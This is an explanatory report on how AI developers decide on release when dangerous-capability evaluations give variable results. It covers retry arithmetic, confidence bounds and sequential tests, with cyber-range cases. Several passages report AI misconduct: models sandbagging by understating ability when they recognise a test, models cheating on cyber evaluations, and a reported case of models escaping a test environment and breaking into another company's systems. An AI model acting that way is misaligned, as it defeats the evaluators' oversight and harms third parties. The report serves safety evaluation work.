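# Release Decisions When Dangerous-Capability Evaluations of AI Models Give Variable Results

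## What a release gate is and what makes a result variable

A release gate is a rule or review that an AI model must pass before its developer makes it available to other people. Most large AI companies have written such gates into public safety policies. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, listed twelve companies with such a policy, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nine of the twelve had set capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the company's policy requires stronger safeguards or no release. The dangers these policies most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research itself.

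The developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations to learn how a model's capabilities compare with a threshold. These test whether the model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Some are quizzes about laboratory work with viruses. Others ask the model to break into a practice computer network, or measure how much better novices do on a laboratory exercise with the model than without it.

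These tests can give different results when repeated, but a release gate still requires a yes-or-no decision. A language model usually produces text by picking each next word at random from a weighted set of candidates, so two attempts at the same problem can diverge early and end differently. A run is one attempt by the model at one task, and an evaluation is nondeterministic if its result can change when someone repeats it under the same stated settings. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, lists this variation between runs among the difficulties that developers face in choosing tests. Faults in the test can also cause results to vary.

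### Capability, refusal and propensity

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from a Washington think tank, defines a dangerous capability as a skill that materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. An explanation of uranium enrichment does little for a person with no centrifuges, but could be more useful to a state that already has the scientists and the industry. Evaluators therefore have to choose a harm and an actor first, and then ask what the model adds to what that actor already has.

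A test of safeguards measures whether the model will refuse harmful requests. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), for instance, describes an evaluation of the model's willingness to assist with serious crimes, from hacking to the planning of biological weapons. Refusal is the desired result in such a test, but in a capability evaluation it hides the ability the tester is trying to measure. That ability still matters because users can get around refusals with jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safety training) or by training the model further. According to the Frontier Model Forum, good practice is to keep a low-refusal version of the model for testing, and to check whether a low score comes from a real lack of ability, from refusal, or from "sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance by the model). Drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget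 is called elicitation.

Propensity is what a model tends to do without being asked. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, treats capability and propensity as separate measurements. Testers assess capabilities to learn what harm is possible, and propensities to learn how likely the system is to use those capabilities. One can change without the other. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two studies of manipulation. The first counted how often the model used manipulative techniques in conversation. The second enrolled 610 people online and measured whether talking to the model changed their beliefs and behaviour more than flashcards did. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, even when its only instruction was to help someone reach a decision, but the company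 found no statistically significant difference in how well the two models' manipulation worked. Google relied mainly on the second study to decide whether the model was near the threshold.

Capability and propensity cannot be separated perfectly. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) presents evidence that models with similar capability profiles differ predictably in performance depending on traits such as risk aversion. A risk-averse model might therefore score below its actual capability. A single event can also reveal both capability and propensity. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

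### From a score to a release decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual workflow. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for the harmful activity, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, this triggers some action, such as withholding the model. Each step is visible in Google's cybersecurity testing of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

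The proxy tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which an attacker proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data. Twelve were at the hardest level. The model could run commands and scripts and search the web, and it got between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge. Google DeepMind counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven of the twelve, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the eleven through shortcuts the designers had not intended. Experts read the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have solved both the intended way too, and left them in the count.

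Eleven out of twelve put the model over Google's alert threshold. An alert threshold is a test score set below the capability threshold, and crossing it triggers closer examination. The gap between the two is meant to give the company time to respond. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains that if a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of testing will reach the capability threshold. When a model crosses the alert threshold, the current policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), calls for a response plan and an assessment of how close the model is to the capability threshold, with internal and external experts as needed. The plan may include a new alert threshold if the model still looks far from the capability threshold.

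For Gemini 3 Pro, the closer examination included a second, harder set of thirteen challenges, each simulating a complete attack with several stages. The model solved none of them end to end. Google's experts concluded that it had not reached the capability threshold, which Google calls a "critical capability level". The company judged the model acceptable for deployment and kept precautions against cyber misuse in place.

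So a model that had solved nearly every hard challenge was released. That was not necessarily a mistake, because Google defines the capability threshold as enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, not as a number of challenges solved. Somebody has to judge what eleven flags, or no completed attacks in thirteen, imply about whether a model meets that definition. Policies differ in how much they leave to such judgement. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, while Microsoft deliberately uses qualitative thresholds for flexibility. Barnett and Thiergart identify a usually unstated assumption at this step, that a model is unlikely to be dangerous if evaluators cannot get it to perform well on the proxy tasks. The thirteen unsolved challenges are reassuring only to the extent that a real attacker would need the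 skills they test, and only if the testers got the model to perform at its best.

A company can sometimes release a model that has reached a capability threshold. Google DeepMind's policy allows this once the company has added safeguards, written a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and obtained approval from an internal governance body. The version of OpenAI's policy that METR quotes has two levels. A model at "High" needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at "Critical" also needs them during development.

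Google also uses a verdict between yes and no. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it labels the model accordingly and applies mitigations in case it has. Google did this for weapons-related knowledge in Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, until further analysis convinced the company that the model was below the threshold. Such verdicts may be becoming more common. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, an October 2026 commentary on Google's newest model, Zvi observes that the company's summary "cannot rule out various thresholds".

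### Why success is bad news

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a model "fails" when it cannot do a dangerous task, such as planning an attack or fixing a virus protocol, and its release can go ahead. In most engineering, a failed test means that someone has found a fault and the product should wait. The Frontier Model Forum uses "fail" in the first sense when it warns that a model may fail an assessment with today's tools and pass the same one with tools released later. The later pass is the worrying result, because a model can fail the release gate by passing every task it is given.

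Avoiding both words is safer. A success is a run in which the model completes the hazardous task, which raises its score but is bad for safety. A run or evaluation gives an adverse result if it indicates that the model has the hazardous capability, and a clean result if it shows no sign of that capability.

A developer can wrongly treat a model as below a capability threshold (false clearance) or as above it (false alarm). Weak elicitation is an obvious cause of false clearance, since evaluators who never find the right prompt or tool will see low scores from a capable model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds another possible cause, a model that recognises the test and understates what it can do. As an example of false alarm, if Google's experts had found that the two shortcuts bypassed all the difficulty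 of their challenges, counting those challenges as solved would have pushed the assessment towards this error.

The Frontier Model Forum holds that missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running additional tests, and that developers may therefore prefer to examine too many models. That argument is persuasive when a false alarm leads only to extra testing, its mildest consequence. A false alarm at the gate itself can hold back a useful product, including one that defenders would have used to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. False clearance is still harder to undo if a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because nobody can recall the copies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* stated in 2025 that current tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, so a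 model with a clean result may still have that capability.

### Two ways to summarise the same runs

Researchers have two common measures for a model that sometimes succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed. If every run has the same chance of success, p, and the runs are independent of one another, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

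pass^k = p^k

If a model completes a task half the time and k is five, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97 per cent, while the chance of five successes in a row is 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. The same model therefore looks almost certain to succeed by the first measure and too unreliable to depend on by the second. The two measures are identical for a single run, and the gap between them grows with the number of runs.

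Pass^k suits a company that wants an AI agent to handle customers' bookings, where every error does harm. Pass@k better fits an attacker who can try again and needs only one attempt to work. Google's rule for the cyber challenges, which requires one flag in up to 200 attempts, is a form of pass@k. In its tests of machine-learning research, Google DeepMind took the best score from samples of 16 runs for most tasks. It used the average for a task where the model had no access to its own score and so could not pick out its best attempt.

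Inconsistency can also count in a model's favour at the gate. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness (the ability to work out and exploit details of its own deployment) but performed inconsistently on the others, and it cited that inconsistency as the reason the model stayed below the alert threshold. In the hacking tests, by contrast, an occasional success was enough for a "solved". The choice of measure is therefore part of the safety decision, though there may be a good reason for the difference. A model that tries and fails to slip past its overseers could get caught, whereas a hacker whose script fails can usually run it again.

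### Two successes in ten runs

Suppose a developer's evaluation consists of one hazardous task. The model gets access to a copy of a company's network, sealed off from the internet, and has to take control of the backup server. The developer runs the task ten times with the same model, instructions, tools and time limit. The model succeeds in two runs. In the other eight, it gets stuck or runs out of time.

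The observed success rate is 20 per cent, but with only ten runs the true rate could be much lower or higher. An attacker who could keep retrying would have a better chance of success than in a single run. Nobody has yet checked whether the two successes were genuine, or whether a broken tool caused some of the eight failures. With the release date close, should this result block the release, count as one piece of evidence among others, or be set aside as unreliable?

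One answer is that a single verified success is enough, because it shows that the model can take control of the server, and eight failures do not change that. Another is to hold the model back until the developer has shown, at a stated level of confidence, that the true success rate is below a limit set in advance.

Other people would give the ten runs to experts, who would weigh them with everything else known about the model and lean towards caution where doubt remains. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the safety documentation for one of its products, describes a similarly cautious decision. OpenAI applied its High-level safeguards for biology while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A final group would set the evaluation aside, arguing that a test that gives different results for the same model is faulty,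 and would use it in release decisions only after someone has fixed it.

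## The view that one verified success is enough

In the backup server example, the model succeeded in two of ten runs. On this view, if even one of those successes was genuine, the developer should not release the model without stronger safeguards.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that completing a task "conclusively establishes" that a model has the capability. A failed run proves much less, because weak elicitation may have caused it. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5 per cent of the buffer overflows (a common memory flaw) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. The Naptime project then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

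A newer case comes from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It covers six hacking tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. With a tight limit on how much text it could process, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time but was unreliable on the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too, which showed that the limit had caused the earlier failures.

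### The arithmetic of retrying

An attacker whose first attempt fails can try again. If each run succeeds with probability p, then k independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success, called pass@k, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k. It rises quickly with k even when p is modest.

| Success rate per run | 10 tries | 20 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.3% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |
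| 5% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 92.3% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 39.5% |

If the server-hacking model's true success rate is the 20 per cent observed, an attacker with twenty tries is almost certain to get in. The eight failures would have used some of that attacker's time and computing power.

If a model succeeds in 5 per cent of runs, a developer who runs the task ten times has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who tries fifty times will very probably succeed at least once. A small test is therefore more likely to miss a rare ability than to reveal it, which is a good reason not to discount two successes in ten runs because the other eight failed.

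### A real attack that works some of the time

Mixed results like this now occur in practice. AISI has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines across four subnets (separate sections of the network). The attack path has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The model starts with access to the network and must do the rest alone. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each run has a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

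In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack on the range. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. The seven incomplete attempts did not weaken that conclusion. AISI's caveats concerned the range, which had no active defenders or defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts.

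Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. It said the reason was the model's large increase in capabilities, so the range result alone does not explain the decision.

Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on the systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, and AISI warned that this did not prove the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. By May, AISI had tested a later checkpoint (saved version) of the model. That version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

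With only ten attempts, the rise from three completions to six is weak evidence of improvement. If the two checkpoints were equally able, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. This uncertainty matters for measuring the speed of progress, but not for deciding whether the model can complete the attack at all, since the April result had already shown that it can.

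In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model whose weights its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, was about to publish. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the cyber range The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. Four publicly released models with closed weights had already completed the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. From Kimi K3's single completion, the two institutes concluded that it could autonomously attack small, weakly defended systems when someone directed it to and gave it access.

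The institutes could easily have missed the completion. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10 per cent, ten attempts would produce no completion about 35 per cent of the time, and the institutes would have seen only a model that tended to stall around halfway. Comparable figures for the newest models may become harder to obtain. In September 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI before release.

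### How developers count attempts

Google DeepMind comes closest to the one-success rule in how it scores its hacking challenges, where capturing one flag counted as a solve. Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven challenges, which led to a closer examination but did not block its release. Google therefore treats one success as proof that the model can do a task, but not as enough to decide whether to release the model.

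Anthropic has reported average success rates on Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Mythos Preview's system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests and safeguards), Anthropic ran 35 of the challenges with ten attempts at each, and Mythos Preview succeeded every time. With a perfect score, averaging gives the same result as counting a challenge as solved after one success. The two methods can differ for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, which averaged 89 per cent over thirty attempts per challenge. It may have failed a few challenges every time, or solved all of them most of the time. Someone looking for proof of a particular ability would need the number of successes on each challenge.

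One solved task would not decide whether a model crosses one of Anthropic's biological or chemical thresholds. The company combines evaluation scores with trials with human participants, work by outside experts and the trend across successive versions of the model, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

OpenAI has published benchmark results both for a first attempt and for several attempts. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of the company's September 2026 announcement, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0 per cent of SRE-Bench tasks on the first attempt and 99.2 per cent within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9 per cent on the first attempt and 68.7 per cent within four.

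OpenAI counts much more strictly when it tests safeguards. In one set of jailbreak tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an automated attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The same reasoning applies to capability tests, because the person who retries a jailbreak may also retry a network attack.

### Where the number of attempts should come from

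This view faces a serious difficulty because pass@k approaches 1 as k grows, for any p above zero. A model that succeeds on average once in a million runs is nearly certain to succeed at least once in ten million. Language models generate words partly at random, so almost any written answer has some tiny chance of appearing. With unlimited retries, nearly every model would count as dangerous, and the measure would no longer distinguish between models.

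The value of k therefore has to come from a threat model, a description of who might attack, with what resources and against what target. The attacker's budget is one limit on k. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a full run on the company network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A thousand dollars would buy 11 runs with either Opus model, 21 with GLM-5.2 and 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of these models on the range, so many of those 840 runs might be spent on an attack it can never finish. If a model succeeds in 20 per cent of runs at $85 each, a first success would cost $425 on average, which a criminal group could easily afford.

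The one-success rule also gives developers an incentive to run fewer tests. If a model succeeds 1 per cent of the time, a developer that runs the task ten times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a success, while one that runs it 200 times has about an 87 per cent chance. The more careful developer is therefore far more likely to have its model blocked. The remedy is to set the number of runs before testing, based on how many attempts an attacker could make. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, for instance by working with a version of the model that has had no safety training. They doubt that current evaluations meet this standard.

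Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, recommends a different rule in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025). Evaluators run each task several times and plot the success rate against difficulty. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a rate chosen in advance, such as 10 per cent, so a lucky solve on one very hard task has little effect on the level. But a 10 per cent success rate is low only for an attacker with few tries, since 22 independent tries would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. The cut-off therefore also has to depend on k, the number of tries. To show that a model's success rate is below the cut-off, the developer would also need an upper confidence bound, the highest success rate still compatible with the observed runs.

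### When an attacker cannot simply retry

The formula assumes that every run has the same independent chance of success. On SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7 per cent of tasks within four attempts, but it would have solved about 96 per cent if its average single-attempt success rate of 55.9 per cent had applied to every run. Roughly seven in ten of the tasks that it would fail on a first attempt were still unsolved after four, presumably because some were beyond it or because it kept repeating the same mistake. A benchmark average therefore cannot be used as p. This is less of a problem in the server example, where both successes came on the one task in question. An attacker can also vary the instructions between tries, which makes repeated mistakes less likely.

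Retrying also helps only if the attacker can recognise the attempt that worked. A hacker can tell when he has gained control of a backup server, but a novice with twenty protocols for growing a virus, four of them sound, may be unable to tell which four. Choosing one at random gives a 20 per cent chance of a good protocol, even though the model had a 98.8 per cent chance of writing at least one in twenty attempts. The novice could test the protocols in a laboratory, but each trial takes materials and perhaps weeks of work. A trained biologist could discard many of the bad ones by reading them. For biological tasks, the right k therefore depends heavily on which attacker the developer is worried about, and pass@1 may be the fairer measure for a novice working alone.

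Detection is a stronger objection in cybersecurity, where a defender who notices the third attempt may shut the attacker out before the fourth. This point comes up in OpenAI's forecasts of its own models' abilities. Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says* quotes the remark that brute-force attacks "in any defended environment" would "be caught pretty easily".

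The effect is easy to calculate. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker shut out for good. Each attempt then succeeds with probability p, ends the campaign with probability (1 − p)d, or leaves the attacker free to try again. The chance of ever succeeding, even with unlimited money, is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

When p is 20 per cent and d is 50 per cent, this comes to one in three. More computing power cannot raise that figure, because detection limits the chance of success in a way that the simple retry formula does not include.

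Many criminals, though, don't care which company they break into. Someone who tries twenty similar companies, with a one-in-three chance at each, is almost certain to break into at least one. An attacker can also rehearse on a private copy of the target's software, where nobody is watching. Detection therefore protects a particular, well-guarded target, such as a power station, much more than it protects the many poorly defended firms.

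The last difficulty with retrying is that serious attacks have many steps. If a model has a 95 per cent chance at each of 32 steps and one failure ends the attempt, it completes the whole sequence only 19 per cent of the time. Success on a single step is therefore weak evidence that a model can carry out an attack. A success on The Last Ones does not have this weakness, because the model has completed the whole sequence. And in many computer attacks, a failed step does not end the attempt. If the attacker can retry each failed step once, the chance of finishing rises from 19 to about 92 per cent. Retrying is harder in laboratory work, where a spoiled culture may force the novice to start again from the beginning.

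### What a success proves

A model can complete a task without using the ability that the task was meant to test. For example, it may have seen the answer in its training data. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Published information about the flaws probably contributed to some of the original successes. Models also cheat, and AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

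On this view, a developer must therefore verify a success by reading the transcript and confirming that the model did the work. A success that fails this check does not show that the model has the ability in question. Checking can also produce a result that is unfavourable to the developer. A score of 39 per cent on fresh flaws is far from perfect, but each genuine solve still proves that the model can attack a flaw whose solution it has not seen.

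A success is harder to doubt on some tests than on others. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, which tests models on current commercial software and hardware, with no planted weakness and no prepared route to the goal, so there is no answer key to leak. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the challenges rated Easy, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even a fully verified success proves only that the model can do that task under those conditions. Barnett and Thiergart, who make the existence-proof argument, also say that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another. For example, OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity concerns finding unknown flaws and developing ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Completing the cyber range The Last Ones would not show this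 ability, because the range is not well protected and contains planted weaknesses.

One success can therefore settle the release decision only if the task is at least as hard as the harm described by the capability threshold. If the developer in the server example had set its threshold at taking over a small, undefended company network, one genuine success would put the model over it despite the eight failures. If the threshold concerned banks or power grids, the two successes would instead be a reason to run harder tests.

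## The view that the success rate must be shown to lie below a limit

Suppose the model had failed to take over the backup server in all ten runs. A developer that holds a model back only after a verified success would have released it, although it might still succeed once in every ten or twenty attempts. On a stricter view, the developer sets a limit, p0, on the success rate per run before testing, according to how much risk it will accept. It releases the model only if the runs show, at a stated level of confidence, that the true rate p is below p0. Otherwise it withholds the model, even if nobody has ever seen it succeed.

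In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat such a claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester starts by assuming that p is at least p0 and drops the assumption only if it would make the observed runs very unlikely. The test is one-sided because the developer only needs to know how high p could be.

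### What a clean sheet rules out

The formula for an attacker's retries applies to the developer's test as well: the chance of no success in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the smaller that chance. At some value of p it is exactly 5 per cent, and any higher rate would make a clean sheet rarer still. That value is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

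For large n the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Runs, all clean | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Ten runs without a success therefore do not rule out a success rate as high as 26 per cent. A model that breaks into the server in one run out of five would fail all ten runs about 11 per cent of the time. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, the developer needs 299 runs without a success.

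The same reasoning works when some runs succeed. If two runs in ten succeed, the upper bound is the value of p at which two or fewer successes would have a 5 per cent chance, which is 50.7 per cent. An exact two-sided 95 per cent interval, which allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end, runs from 2.5 to 55.6 per cent. The model in the server example might therefore succeed in more than half of its runs. The bottom of the interval is well above the 1 per cent limit, so the result is good evidence that the model's success rate exceeds that limit.

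A developer can decide in advance to tolerate a few successes if it makes more runs. For a 1 per cent limit, it needs 473 runs to allow one success and 628 to allow two. The longer test may suit the developer better because it is less likely to block a model whose true rate is well below the limit. A model with a true rate of 0.1 per cent has about a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 299 runs, and a rule that allows no successes would block it. With 473 runs and one success allowed, the chance of blocking it falls to about 8 per cent.

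The stricter view is more lenient in one respect, because it allows a developer to release a model that can do the task but rarely does. A developer could verify one success in 473 runs and still release the model, while somebody who thinks one success is enough would refuse. The disagreement is about how many attempts attackers can make, since a success rate of 0.2 per cent matters a great deal if they can make hundreds but very little if they can make only three.

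Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests for small samples and plot their power, which is the chance that a test shows the rate to be below the limit when it really is. A ten-run test with a 1 per cent limit has no power, because even zero successes in ten runs would not show that the rate is below 1 per cent. When they applied their tests to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. The models may well have lacked those capabilities, but the evaluations had too few runs to establish it.

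### Stopping a test early

Hundreds of runs cost money, so a developer will want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But recalculating the upper bound after every run, and stopping the first time it drops below the limit, raises the chance of a false clearance. If the limit is 10 per cent, the developer would stop after 29 runs with no success, 46 with one, 61 with two or 76 with three. For a model whose true rate is exactly 10 per cent, a test fixed in advance at any one of those lengths would give a false clearance less than 5 per cent of the time. Because this developer can clear the model at any of them, the chance of a false clearance reaches about 10 per cent by the 76th run, and it keeps growing with further runs. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary p-value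 (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the starting assumption is true) is certain to reject that assumption eventually, even when it is correct.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which dates from the 1940s, solves the problem. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, adapts it to repeated runs. To use the test in a release gate, the developer could choose two success rates to compare, the 10 per cent limit and a rate it considers comfortably safe, say 1 per cent. It would also choose the error rates it will accept, here 5 per cent for false clearance and 10 per cent for false alarm. It would then keep a running ratio, starting at 1, of the probability of the observed results at the safe rate to their probability at the limit.

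A clean run has a probability of 0.99 at the safe rate and 0.90 at the dangerous rate, so the developer multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, after each clean run. After each success, the developer multiplies it by 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. If the ratio reaches 18, which is (1 − 0.10)/0.05, the developer stops testing and releases the model. If the ratio falls to 0.105 or below, which is 0.10/(1 − 0.05), the developer stops testing and blocks the release. Otherwise, the developer makes another run.

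If a model never succeeds, the ratio reaches 18 after 31 runs. A single success divides the ratio by ten, so reaching 18 then takes 56 runs in total. The server-hacking model would be ruled out by its second success at the latest, because two successes and eight unsuccessful runs leave the ratio at about 0.02.

A fixed-length test with the same error limits needs 46 runs, with at most one success allowed. The sequential test averages about 38 runs when the true rate is 1 per cent and about 21 when it is 10 per cent. For a model that cannot do the task at all, it needs 31 runs, a third fewer than the fixed-length test. This is consistent with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, whose sequential procedure needs up to 40 per cent fewer runs on average when the capability is absent.

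Checking the ratio after every run does no harm. If the true success rate is p, each run multiplies the ratio on average by 1.1 − p, which is exactly 1 at the 10 per cent limit and less than 1 above it. For a dangerous model, the ratio therefore behaves like a gambler's money when he starts with one dollar in a fair or losing game. He has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever holding twenty dollars, no matter when he chooses to stop. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues build their audits on this betting argument. A developer that wants a strict 5 per cent guarantee can raise the mark for release from 18 to 20, which requires one more run for a model with no successes.

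*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to problems that nobody listed in advance. The method maintains an upper bound on the probability that the next run will reveal a new kind of failure, and the developer can stop testing once that bound drops below a chosen threshold. The paper's examples are mishaps with software agents, such as leaked access keys and deleted databases. The bound does not cover failures that testing has already found, which the developer still has to fix or plan for.

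Some early-stopping tools stop testing once an estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents one such tool, from AISI. In nine trials, each with about 200 questions and ten runs per question, it cut the number of runs by 57 to 97 per cent with little change in the scores. But precision alone does not settle a release decision. The user chooses the required precision, and in these trials the tool could stop when the interval around a score was narrower than five percentage points. An interval from 0 to 4.9 per cent does not show whether the rate is below a 1 per cent limit. To address this, the tool has a stricter requirement for measured rates below 1 per cent. By default, the interval must then be five times narrower, which in these trials means less than one percentage point wide, unless a fallback rule detects that more runs have stopped improving the estimate.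 The nine trials never triggered the stricter requirement, because the weakest model scored about 5 per cent, but Pilditch tested it separately.

### How far a clean sheet should change anyone's mind

A confidence bound shows which success rates remain possible, but not how much a clean result should reduce concern. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the model is risky divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the stronger the evidence of safety. Kaur's examples count harmful answers to prompts, but the arithmetic is the same for hazardous tasks.

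AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful prompts. Suppose that a risky model gives a harmful answer 0.1 per cent of the time and an acceptable one 0.05 per cent. The risky model would get through all 520 prompts without a harmful answer 59.4 per cent of the time (0.999^520), and the acceptable model 77.1 per cent of the time (0.9995^520). The likelihood ratio of risky to acceptable is therefore 0.77. After 520 answers with none harmful, someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely would lower their estimate of the chance that the model is risky only from 50 to about 44 per cent.

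At higher rates the same benchmark does much better. If the rates to tell apart are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, 458 clean prompts are enough to shift the odds tenfold towards safety. At 0.1 against 0.05 per cent, that takes 4,602. With a fixed budget of N prompts, there is consequently a rate below which no clean sheet can be convincing:

p_min ≈ −ln(τ) / (N(1 − r))

Here τ is the likelihood ratio that the developer wants to reach, and r is the acceptable rate divided by the risky one. If the developer runs 100,000 prompts, sets r at one half, and aims only to halve the odds that the model is risky, p_min is about 0.0014 per cent, or one in 72,000. For a hacking exercise so expensive that the developer can run it only 300 times, p_min is nearly half a per cent. Kaur does not claim that any weapons category lies below its p_min, because the true rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured. If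 a category does lie below it, Kaur recommends that the developer stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other kinds of evidence.

Kaur also compares finding no harms with finding one. For 520 prompts and r at one half, the two results are equally strong evidence when the risky rate is 0.133 per cent. Below that rate, one harm is the stronger evidence. At 0.01 per cent, for example, it nearly doubles the odds that the model is risky, while finding no harms hardly changes them. Above 0.133 per cent, finding no harms is the stronger evidence, because harm is common enough for its absence to be surprising. At 0.2 per cent, finding none shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of about 1.7, while one harm shifts them towards danger by a factor of only about 1.2.

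At still higher rates the comparison can be misleading. According to Kaur, a run with no harms at a 1 per cent rate carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one. But at that rate both results suggest that the model is acceptable, because a risky model would be expected to produce about five harms in 520 prompts and an acceptable one between two and three. Kaur notes this reversal in what a single harm indicates, which begins at a rate of about 0.27 per cent.

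These comparisons concern how often a model does something harmful. On the separate question of whether the model can do it at all, Kaur agrees that, when successes are rare, one reproduced success is far stronger evidence than a set of runs with no successes.

### Why thirty runs of one task are not thirty tasks

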